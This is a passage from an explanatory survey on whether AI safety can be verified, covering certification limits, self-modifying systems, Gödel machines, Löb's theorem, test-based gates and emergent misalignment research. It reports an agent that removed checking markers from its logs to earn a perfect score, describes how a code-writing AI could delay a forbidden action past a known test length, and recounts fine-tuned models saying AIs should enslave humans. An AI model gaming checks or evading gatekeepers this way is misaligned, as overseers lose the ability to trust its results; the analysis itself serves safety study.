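Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite system can take far too long. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴, so each has a correct move, but no computer could find them all by exhaustive search. This is a fair concern for some properties, but others are trivial to check across the same positions. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, because it only moves diagonally. So the number of states in a system doesn't determine how hard a given property is to verify.

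### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a more detailed account of which properties are out of reach. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook must back every verdict with a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. Programs may run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements separately:

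- Safety: the program never performs a specified forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
- Response: the program eventually answers every input.

A violation of the safety requirement is easy to certify. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden operation, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. But no sound rulebook can certify every safe program. As in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, a program can simulate *M* and perform the forbidden operation once *M* halts. This program is safe exactly when *M* runs forever, so certifying every safe program of this kind would require proving, for every *M* that runs forever, that it never halts.

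Some violations of confidentiality are also impossible to certify. Suppose a program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first simulates *M* and publishes 0 only if *M* halts. If *M* never halts, the program leaks the secret, because it publishes 0 in one case and nothing in the other. But an observer who has seen nothing so far can't tell whether the program will stay silent forever or is just slow. Other leaks are easy to certify, such as when a program publishes 0 for one secret and 1 for the other. Compliance can't always be certified either, for the same reason as with safety. A program that publishes the secret only if *M* halts is compliant only if *M* never halts.

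A finite record also cannot show that a program meets or violates the response requirement. An input still waiting for its answer may get one at the next step, and later inputs may go unanswered even if every input so far has been answered. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that receives a number *n*, simulates *M* for *n* steps, and answers unless *M* has halted by then. It answers every input if and only if *M* never halts.

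| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

All three results follow from a more general theorem, which says that evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events can show that it has been met, whatever happens later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule-writers to require visible acts where they can, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. Compliance with such a requirement can be checked, but the requirement can't replace a prohibition, because a program could publish the attestation and then perform the forbidden operation.

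Programs that are hard to certify can be short and readable. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle wrote a program that checks the even numbers in order and performs the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. He ran it for a million steps, long enough to check every even number up to about two million, and it never performed the operation. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, performed it at step 1,001. A gatekeeper can refuse the Goldbach program, and a proof of the conjecture would certify that the program is safe.

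### The safe program that a rulebook omits

For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, *q*, that the rulebook fails to certify. *q* contains the rulebook's verifier and has access to its own code. It searches all possible certificates for one that certifies *q* as safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified *q*, *q* would be unsafe, so a sound rulebook never certifies it. The search therefore never succeeds, and *q* is safe. *q* is longer than the verifier by a fixed number of bits. Pérez-Acle built *q* for four sound verifiers of 64 to 409 characters. Each *q* was about 940 characters longer than its verifier, and none performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

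Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can see that *q* is safe and add it to the list. The longer rulebook still omits another program of the same kind, and every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. Omitting *q* does no practical harm, because *q* only searches for its own certificate. The proof doesn't show that a rulebook must omit a program that somebody wants to use.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a similar program to argue that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define these words strictly. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. People *trust* it if they assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

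In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the AI system on the program's own code. If the system outputs that the program always halts, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts at once. An accurate system can't output that the program always halts, so the program does halt. People who assume that the system is accurate can prove this, but the system can't output it.

By this definition, a system that fails on one artificial program is not human-level, even if it outperforms people on every program anyone wants to run. The human proof also assumes that the system is accurate. Without that assumption, people know only that the program halts *if* the system is accurate, and nothing in the proof prevents a system from stating that conditional too. Panigrahy and Sharan report a similar limit for systems that give calibrated probabilities, but they also accept that a system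 could meet looser versions of all three requirements. An accurate system that sometimes declines to answer is a sound but incomplete verifier, and their theorem does not rule out trusted systems of that kind.

### Time limits

If a program may run for at most *T* steps, a gatekeeper can decide whether it performs the forbidden operation by running it for *T* steps in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

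Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. For any checker, he writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program then performs the forbidden operation if the checker returns "permitted" early enough to leave time for it, and does nothing if the checker returns "forbidden", so either verdict is wrong. A checker can avoid this error only by using nearly the whole time limit, which leaves the program no time to act.

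Pérez-Acle built such adversaries for eight checkers and eight time limits between 8 and 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time. Each of the other seven was wrong about its own adversary at every limit. These seven included one that simulated the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that tossed a coin.

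Some of those errors are harmless. A checker that rejects any code containing the forbidden operation will reject its adversary, which then does nothing. The checker has therefore rejected a safe program, but it is fast and sound.

Finite memory also makes safety decidable in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory must stop or repeat an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps, so running it for that long shows whether it will ever perform the forbidden operation. With only 100 bits, this would take about 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. Pérez-Acle's safety requirement covers only one run on one fixed input. Checking a program on every possible 32-bit input would take more than four billion runs.

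### Claims that safe networks cannot exist

In two preprints, Yao makes the stronger claim that perfectly safe AI is mathematically impossible, not just hard to verify. In the first, *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao argues that verifying safety is *coNP-complete* even when some errors are acceptable. For such problems, checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to rule out counterexamples in every case. Yao constructs a system with *m* input bits that is safe on an input exactly when a given logical formula is true there. Proving the system safe then means proving that the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs.

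This proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. A single bad input produces an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so a tolerance below that allows no errors at all. The threshold shrinks as m grows, and with 30 or more input bits it is less than one in a billion. The proof then doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion, contrary to Yao's argument that high-stakes applications need about that tolerance and that it falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. A developer could run about three billion random tests and, if none failed, claim with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a billion, provided that the inputs in use came from the same distribution as the tests.

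Yao also claims that the robustly safe weight settings of a *ReLU* network have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being one of them. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, and claims that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the required level. But if the margin is above that level, continuity implies that every sufficiently small change keeps it there.

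A very small network shows the problem. It outputs *wx* + *b* for *x* between 0 and 1, and any output above 10 or below −10 counts as unsafe. Every pair of weights with |*w*| + |*b*| < 10 is safe, and these pairs fill an area of 200 in the (*w*, *b*) plane. Yao's own experiment also found safe systems, since 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%.

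In another calculation, Yao assumes that exactly one function on *m* input bits is safe, so the share of safe functions is one in 2^(2ᵐ). If a rule instead forbade one output on one input, half of all functions would be safe.

The second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), argues that any useful network is dense with catastrophic failures. For ReLU networks, "catastrophe" means a boundary between two of the flat pieces that make up the network's function. The slope changes there, but the output doesn't jump and nothing harmful has to happen. By this measure, over 40% of the input space of a network with 100 neurons and two inputs is catastrophically unstable. Yao's formula limits a safe network to a complexity of about 0.00003, counted in neurons or parameters, so even a network with one neuron would count as unsafe. Melo and colleagues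 clip an output to keep it between 0 and 1, which creates two such boundaries and so would make a network more dangerous by Yao's measure.

Yao also cites *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors. These are a real problem in trained networks, but they don't show that every boundary between flat pieces is a failure.

### How often random programs cause trouble

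The impossibility proofs use programs designed to defeat a checker. To see how often other programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simple simulated machine with three registers (memory cells that each hold a whole number). A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and permitted it if nothing forbidden had happened. Pérez-Acle established the correct answers separately, for example by showing that a program halted or repeated an earlier state. He never assumed that a program would run forever just because it had run for a long time.

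Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, the 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

With 64 steps or more, the confidentiality test wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and adding steps didn't lower this share. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly refused 5,434 programs. All of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other when the test stopped.

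Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. His design only partly supports this, because he excluded programs whose behaviour he couldn't determine, which would include the hardest cases. An AI system that writes code also doesn't pick instructions at random. If it were trying to get past a gatekeeper and knew the length of the test, it could delay the forbidden operation until after the test. Pérez-Acle makes no claim about how often deployed agents do this.

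### What a verifier has to give up

No verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all programs. If programs can run forever, no verifier can be both sound and complete, however long it takes. If programs have a time limit, a verifier can be both, but on some programs it must run for about as long as the program itself. A trained classifier that labels code as safe or unsafe is fast, but it may certify an unsafe program, so at best it supports a statistical guarantee. A developer who wants a quick verdict and a guarantee without exceptions has to give up completeness.

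Pérez-Acle's *admission theorem* states when an incomplete verifier is good enough. Let *P* be the set of safe programs and *O* the safe programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, perhaps because users need them. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* that includes all of *O* and nothing outside *P*:

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this job exactly when an algorithm can decide membership in some such *A*. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, an algorithm that can confirm membership is enough. The theorem is useful mainly because it does not require classifying every program as safe or unsafe. The Goldbach program, for example, only has to be classified if it is in *O*. But if *O* includes every safe program, the earlier impossibility results apply again.

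Software engineers already work this way. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system checks small extension programs before they run in the system's core and admits only those it can prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof of its safety that a machine can check.

Because *A* is incomplete, it leaves out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on very small systems. Among all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions, his sound methods certified 98.2% for safety. For confidentiality, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose correct answer he knew. They made no mistakes on either property. Cruder rules, which he tested on every possible model with three, four or five states, left out more. A rule that admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states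 but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a rule against publishing anything admitted 35.3% of the compliant models with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

How much these losses matter depends on whether a developer can repair a rejected design. A programmer whose kernel extension fails the eBPF check can often rewrite the offending loop and lose little, but a trained network that fails a check has no such loop to rewrite. If nearly all useful networks lie outside *A*, a sound verifier will keep people safe only by rejecting nearly all of them. The undecidability proofs don't settle whether that is the case.

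## Verifying systems that learn and modify themselves

A certificate covers only the version of a program that the verifier checked, so it no longer applies once the program modifies itself. Suppose a program prints *mk*, where *k* is a random whole number and *m* is 2, and an engineer proves that every output is even. If the program adds 1 to *m* after every thousand outputs, the proof covers only the first thousand, because the next version prints multiples of 3. The loss of a property can be harder to notice in a neural network, since further training on a narrow task sometimes changes behaviour that nobody meant to change.

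If the program adds 2 to *m* instead, *m* stays even, and a one-line proof covers every version the program will ever reach. The proof uses only a fact about the rule that makes the changes, so the engineer doesn't need to know when the changes will come or which version will be running next year.

### A theorem about the next modification

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He asks whether an algorithm could determine, for every program, whether the step leaves its safety status unchanged, so that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can do this under three conditions:

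- The rule makes at least one safe program, *q*, unsafe.
- A program that does nothing, running forever without an output, counts as unsafe and is still unsafe after the modification.
- The result of a modification depends only on what a program computes, not on how someone wrote its code.

The proof is by reduction from the halting problem. For any program *M*, we can write a new program that runs *M* and, if *M* halts, then behaves like *q*. If *M* halts, the new program is equivalent to *q*, so it is safe now and unsafe after the next step. If *M* never halts, the new program does nothing, so it is unsafe both now and after the next step. An algorithm that could always distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem applied one level up.

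He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. This is too strong. Suppose a program starts by doubling its input *y*, and each modification adds 1 to every output. Later versions compute 2*y* + 1, 2*y* + 2 and so on, so the program never computes the same function twice. If "safe" means that the program always gives an answer, every version is safe, because doubling a number always gives an answer and so does adding 1 to the result.

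This rule never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but a small addition changes that. The new rule first checks the program's answer to the input 0. If that answer is 0, the next version never answers any input; otherwise the rule adds 1 as before. The new rule makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always answers 0, and it also meets the other two conditions, so no algorithm can sort all programs correctly under it. Yet if a program starts by computing *y* + 1, its successive versions answer the input 0 with 1, 2, 3 and so on, never with 0, so every version answers every input. We can therefore prove that this program stays safe even though it keeps changing forever.

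Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can decide whether a program *already known to be safe* will still be safe after the next step. His proof doesn't establish this, because in one of its two cases the program is unsafe from the start. The claim is also false for his own example of a rule that meets the conditions. That rule makes a program stop giving an answer for any input other than 0. Every program that always gave an answer therefore loses that property at the next step, so an algorithm can decide correctly by always returning "no".

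The claim is true for other rules. Suppose the rule replaces each program with whatever program it prints when given the input 0. A program known to answer every input could then have any program as its successor, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it answers every input. The same problem would arise for an AI that writes its own successor without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this limit would make the system less able to improve itself.

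Developers could instead check each new version separately, but Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking takes time. If the system keeps running during the check, the new version acts before anyone has certified it. Pausing the system prevents this, but then nobody can use it.

He also argues that a second AI can't take over the checking, because a supervisor able to judge a general, self-modifying system would itself have to be general and self-modifying, and so would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a short program that never changes, however capable the system that writes the proofs. It will reject some safe changes for lack of a proof, as any sound verifier must.

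### Adaptive control

Engineers have certified self-adjusting systems for decades. An *adaptive controller* changes its own settings while it runs, and its designers try to prove that the plant stays stable whatever settings it reaches. A small example shows how such a proof works. Let the plant be

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*,

where *a* is a constant that nobody knows. The controller keeps an estimate *â* of this constant and uses the rules

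*u* = −(*â* + 1)*x*, d*â*/d*t* = *x*².

As long as *x* is not zero, the estimate rises and the controller pushes harder for a given deviation. The proof rests on an invariant. The quantity

*x*² + (*â* − *a* + 1)²

never changes, because its two parts change at exactly opposite rates. Call its value *R*². The deviation *x* can then never exceed *R*. The estimate can't rise beyond *a* − 1 + *R*, so it must level off, which is possible only if *x* goes to zero.

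Suppose *a* is 3, *x* starts at 1 and the estimate starts at 0. Then *R*² is 5. The deviation first grows to about 2.24 and then shrinks to zero, while the estimate passes the correct value of 3 and settles at about 4.24. If *x* starts at 3 instead, the estimate settles at about 5.61. The estimate ends up wrong in both cases. The designer knows neither *a* nor the final setting, but the proof holds for every constant *a*.

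It also assumes that no disturbance acts on the plant and that the controller pushes without delay. Suppose there is a steady disturbance of 1 and a delay of 0.1 time units. The disturbance keeps *x* slightly above zero, so the estimate never stops rising. After the first adjustment the deviation keeps shrinking, so an observer would think the controller was improving. But after roughly 400 time units the push exceeds about 13.9 times the deviation, which makes the loop unstable with this delay, and *x* then begins to swing back and forth, further each time. An engineer can prevent this by capping the estimate, but must know enough about *a* to choose a cap that is high enough to stabilise the plant and low enough to keep the loop stable with the delay.

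The crash of the third X-15, an American rocket plane, shows that a self-adjusting controller can fail badly outside the conditions it suits. The plane's controller adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. It raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, then backed off. This had worked on more than 60 flights. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls, the plane drifted off its heading, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin but was then diving into thicker air, where moving the control surfaces has a much larger effect. The gain needed to come down, but the plane began to pitch up and down, and this oscillation kept the controller from reducing it. The plane broke up, killing Adams.

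The investigators attributed the initial loss of control largely to distraction and a misread instrument, so the controller was only part of the cause. General stability proofs for adaptive control came about a decade later, so no proof had failed. Such a proof would have helped only if its assumptions had covered a dive of that kind.

### Gates and Gödel machines

A system that rewrites its own code can change in more ways than a controller with one adjustable number, and its designers may not find an invariant that covers them all. They can instead use a gate that accepts or rejects each change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that no automatic gate can accept exactly the updates that make a system better, because someone can write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects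 it. They show that a gate that makes random choices can't do this either, even if it is allowed to err up to a third of the time. Even a search that only has to find one improvement in a set of proposals will fail on some set that contains one.

A sound gate is still possible. It rejects the self-referential update, and the system loses one improvement.

The best-known design of this kind is the *Gödel machine*. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts, one that interacts with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as its expected total lifetime reward. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it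 finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching, so the comparison accounts for better rewrites it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. The searcher can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, which add an axiom or apply a rule of inference, so it can't insert an invalid step.

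The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions it would never prove one. This makes the machine less useful but no less safe. A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only utility. If the utility function rewards speed and omits injuries, a rewrite proven to increase utility could still cause more injuries. The proofs also depend on the axioms about the environment, and a false axiom could let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Designers could also require a proof that each rewrite preserves a safety property, but they would still have to write that property down.

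### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A machine that approves its own successor faces a further difficulty from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let *S* be any statement. By Löb's theorem, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* can prove *S*. If *T* could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so by Löb's theorem it could prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

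Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent acts only when it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The agent could try to argue that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only if *T* proves the action safe. But this assumes that whatever *T* proves is true, which the agent can't prove in *T*. The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system if *T* can prove that system sound. That successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the last.

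In "tiling", each agent in a chain builds a similar or better agent. The LessWrong page *tiling agents* explains that, in a deterministic logical setting, the first agent trusts the chain because of a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

The obstacle applies only to proofs in which the successor's safety depends on the truth of whatever the successor proves. An agent can still prove a successor safe on other grounds. For example, if a fixed filter blocks every payment above 100, the successor will stay within that limit even if all its theorems are false. People can also assume that *T* is sound, as mathematicians do with ordinary arithmetic, and certify the whole chain on that assumption. The guarantee is then conditional, as are all guarantees for real software.

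Researchers have proposed several other ways around the obstacle. In 2013, Christiano and colleagues replaced proof with probabilities, an approach that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a partial solution. The 2026 paper drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

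Fallenstein and Soares (2015) named the wider problem *Vingean reflection*. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it requires an agent to trust that its future self will apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, though the agent cannot predict exactly what that future self will do. The agent is therefore predicting a property of its successor. Researchers in this field assume that full prediction is unavailable and look for conditions under which trust is still justified.

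An agent that trusts its future self without good reason may never do what it set out to do. Suppose it has to press a button on some day, no matter which. Today it reasons that it can leave the job until tomorrow, because it trusts its future self to make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow it reasons the same way, and so it never presses the button. *Embedded Agency* calls this the *procrastination paradox*. It also notes that results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

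### Testing instead of proof

Nobody has a practical way to prove that a change to a large AI system is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and the code that directs it. In each round, an agent from the archive proposes a change to its own code, and the changed agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, and later versions can be built from it. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

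The scores are evidence about how a system handles the problems in the test, and a system can get a high score by defeating the test. In one experiment, researchers wanted agents to stop claiming to have run tools they had not run. The researchers' checking code looked for markers in the agents' logs, and one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone.

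Moser and colleagues prove that this kind of gap can persist through any number of rounds. A gate that considers a limited number of updates and evaluates each for a limited time can try them all and reliably find one that raises the score from this limited evaluation, if there is one. But they construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one. For example, suppose the gate scores a system on 100 fixed problems while its users care about 10,000. If each update makes the system solve one more of the 100 and two fewer of the rest, the gate accepts every update and the system gets steadily worse.

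Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result for a gate that uses a larger set of tests at each stage. Some series of programs passes every test at every stage but always fails on the first input outside the set. Both constructions depend on the tests being known in advance. Fresh random tests would catch a program that fails on most inputs, though they could still miss a rare failure.

### How risk adds up over many changes

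Even a reliable gate might eventually let through a bad change. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of destroying a safety property that has survived so far. The chance that the property survives is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 1,000 changes and about 0.005% after 10,000. If the risk per change stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the changes continue.

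But the risk can fall. If change number *n* has a risk of 1%/*n*², the total risk is at most

1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 1% × π²/6,

which is less than 1.7%, even if the changes never end.

A developer can achieve such a schedule by testing each proposed change with more tests than the last. Suppose the developer wants to reject any version that fails in more than one use in 1,000, and accepts a version only if it passes every test in a fresh random set. A version that fails more often than that has less than a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests. For the thousandth proposal, the permitted chance is 1% divided by a million, which requires about 18,400 tests. The number of tests grows slowly because each additional test multiplies a bad version's chance of passing by less than 0.999. Over an unlimited series of proposals, the chance of ever accepting a version that fails too often stays below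 1.7%. This holds even if the proposals come from an opponent who knows the procedure, provided that the tests resemble real use and a version can't detect when it is being tested.

So statistical guarantees for self-modifying systems are possible, but this one allows every accepted version to fail up to once in 1,000 uses. If a single failure is fatal, a version that fails at exactly that rate has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 uses. Limiting rare disasters to one in a billion uses by testing alone would require billions of tests for every proposal.

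Risks don't always accumulate with each change, either. Suppose every change needs a proof of safety, all the proofs go through the same checker, and there is a 0.1% chance that the checker has a fault. The risk from that fault is at most 0.1% over 1,000 changes, because the checker is either sound for all of them or faulty from the start. Calculating the chance of avoiding it as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ would be a mistake, because that assumes an independent 0.1% risk at each change.

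### Whether selection must outrun correction

Landry, Ellen and Petillo argue that an AI that maintains itself without humans can't keep the risk it poses low enough. Their theory, *substrate-needs convergence*, concerns natural selection among the AI's parts, and is meant to hold even if the AI starts out with values that match human ones. In Petillo's account, such an AI repairs, copies and updates its many components. Some changes have effects that even the AI can't foresee, and a few of these effects help a component persist or spread, so components of this kind become more common. Over time, the whole system therefore shifts towards creating the conditions that machines need, and these conditions kill living things. Making silicon chips, for example, already involves temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to people.

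Petillo compares the unwanted variants to cancer cells. The immune system destroys most cancer cells, but some resist it and kill the host. He argues only that the theory is plausible, so he doesn't claim to know whether an AI would be better or worse at destroying unwanted variants than an immune system is at destroying cancer cells.

The disputed premise is that preserving an AI's values takes more control than any system can have. Petillo doesn't prove it, and he has written that the mathematics behind it is beyond his understanding. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen replied that people need to understand the premises before it makes sense to discuss a formal version. Landry relies on what amounts to Rice's theorem. He says a general AI counts as an arbitrary program because nobody can predict what it will learn. This doesn't follow, because a program can keep changing forever under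 a rule that provably preserves a property. The premise therefore remains a conjecture, with no independently confirmed proof.

One critic objected that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups and safety margins so that small errors cancel out. Ellen agreed that this works for copying data and for aircraft, but noted that an aircraft's software doesn't constantly rewrite itself. Another critic suggested that an AI aligned with human interests would see the danger and stop modifying itself, or would help humanity for 20 years and then shut down. Petillo answered that someone else would then build an AI without such restraints. This may be right, but it is a claim about competition between developers, and by making it Petillo gives up the claim that no such AI could remain safe.

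The same critic proposed monitors that watch the AI's other safeguards and one another, and that vote to repair any fault. If there were 100 monitors, and each had an independent 1% chance of being broken at a given moment, the chance that half of them were broken at once would be about 1 in 10⁷¹. But Landry and Ellen would dispute the assumption of independence. If the monitors share a blind spot, a variant that gets past one of them gets past all 100.

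A simple model shows what the two sides would have to establish. Suppose an unwanted variant multiplies by 1 + *s* in each generation, and the monitors then find and remove a fraction *c* of the copies. The variant spreads only if

(1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) > 1.

If the variant grows by 10% per generation and the monitors remove 10%, its numbers shrink by 1% each generation. Correction works in this case even though the monitors miss nine copies out of ten and nobody has predicted which variants will appear. But if the monitors can't recognise the variant, *c* is zero, and after 100 generations there are nearly 14,000 copies for every original one.

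To prove their premise, Landry, Ellen and Petillo would have to show that every possible design eventually produces a harmful variant that spreads faster than monitors can remove it. To refute it for a particular system, a designer would have to show that no such variant can arise there, for example because components can't copy themselves without permission from a part of the system that never changes.

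## How well the behaviour of trained models has been predicted

Nobody has a proof of this kind for today's large language models. Knowledge of their future behaviour comes from measurements of earlier models, smaller models, or a sample of the same model's answers. Some predictions based on these measurements have been very accurate and others have failed badly, depending largely on what people tried to predict.

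### Average error and sudden abilities

In training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its average error at this task is the easiest quantity to forecast. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the error falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, training text and computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

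*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model, because text itself is partly unpredictable. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens the formula gives 1.94, and doubling both numbers lowers this to 1.89. OpenAI used a similar curve for its GPT-4 model. According to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and forecast GPT-4's final error accurately.

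Particular abilities looked much less predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and argued that nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps often came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and only a completely correct answer counts. A steady rise in accuracy per digit can then make the score seem to jump. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets 0.1% of the sums right, but at 80% per digit it gets 11% right, and at 95% it gets 60%.

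This explains many of the jumps, but an all-or-nothing score can still be appropriate, since a payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the intended account. Forecasting when a jump will come also requires knowing in advance which smoothly changing quantity produces it.

More recent work forecasts a range instead of a single score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results on six benchmarks from about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of computing power, they estimated a boundary near the top of the scores. They fitted it to earlier models, then checked whether the expected share of later models, such as 95%, fell below it. On four of the six tasks, the share was off by less than 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept moving up, so a forecast based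 on older models would have been too low.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Knowing how capable a model will be is not enough to predict what it will do. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the best-known surprise of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. But when they asked it harmless questions about unrelated subjects, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, or suggested dangerous pastimes to someone who was bored. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

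Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that GPT-4o with extra training gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without the extra training, GPT-4o almost never did so. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, showed no misalignment after the same training unless the researchers asked for code.

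The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two controls. In one, the researchers kept the requests but replaced the answers with secure code. In the other, they kept the insecure code but had users request it for educational purposes. Neither model became misaligned, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. The number of different examples also mattered, since 500 produced little misalignment.

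Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes this as a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. Rating surprise is a less strict test than forecasting with a probability attached, but these researchers were the people most likely to have predicted the results.

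Even someone who had foreseen the effect would have struggled to predict its size. Turner, Soligo and colleagues built new training sets in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, and Quanta Magazine reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) retested insecure code and found much less misalignment. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. They also point out that Betley's team chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting.

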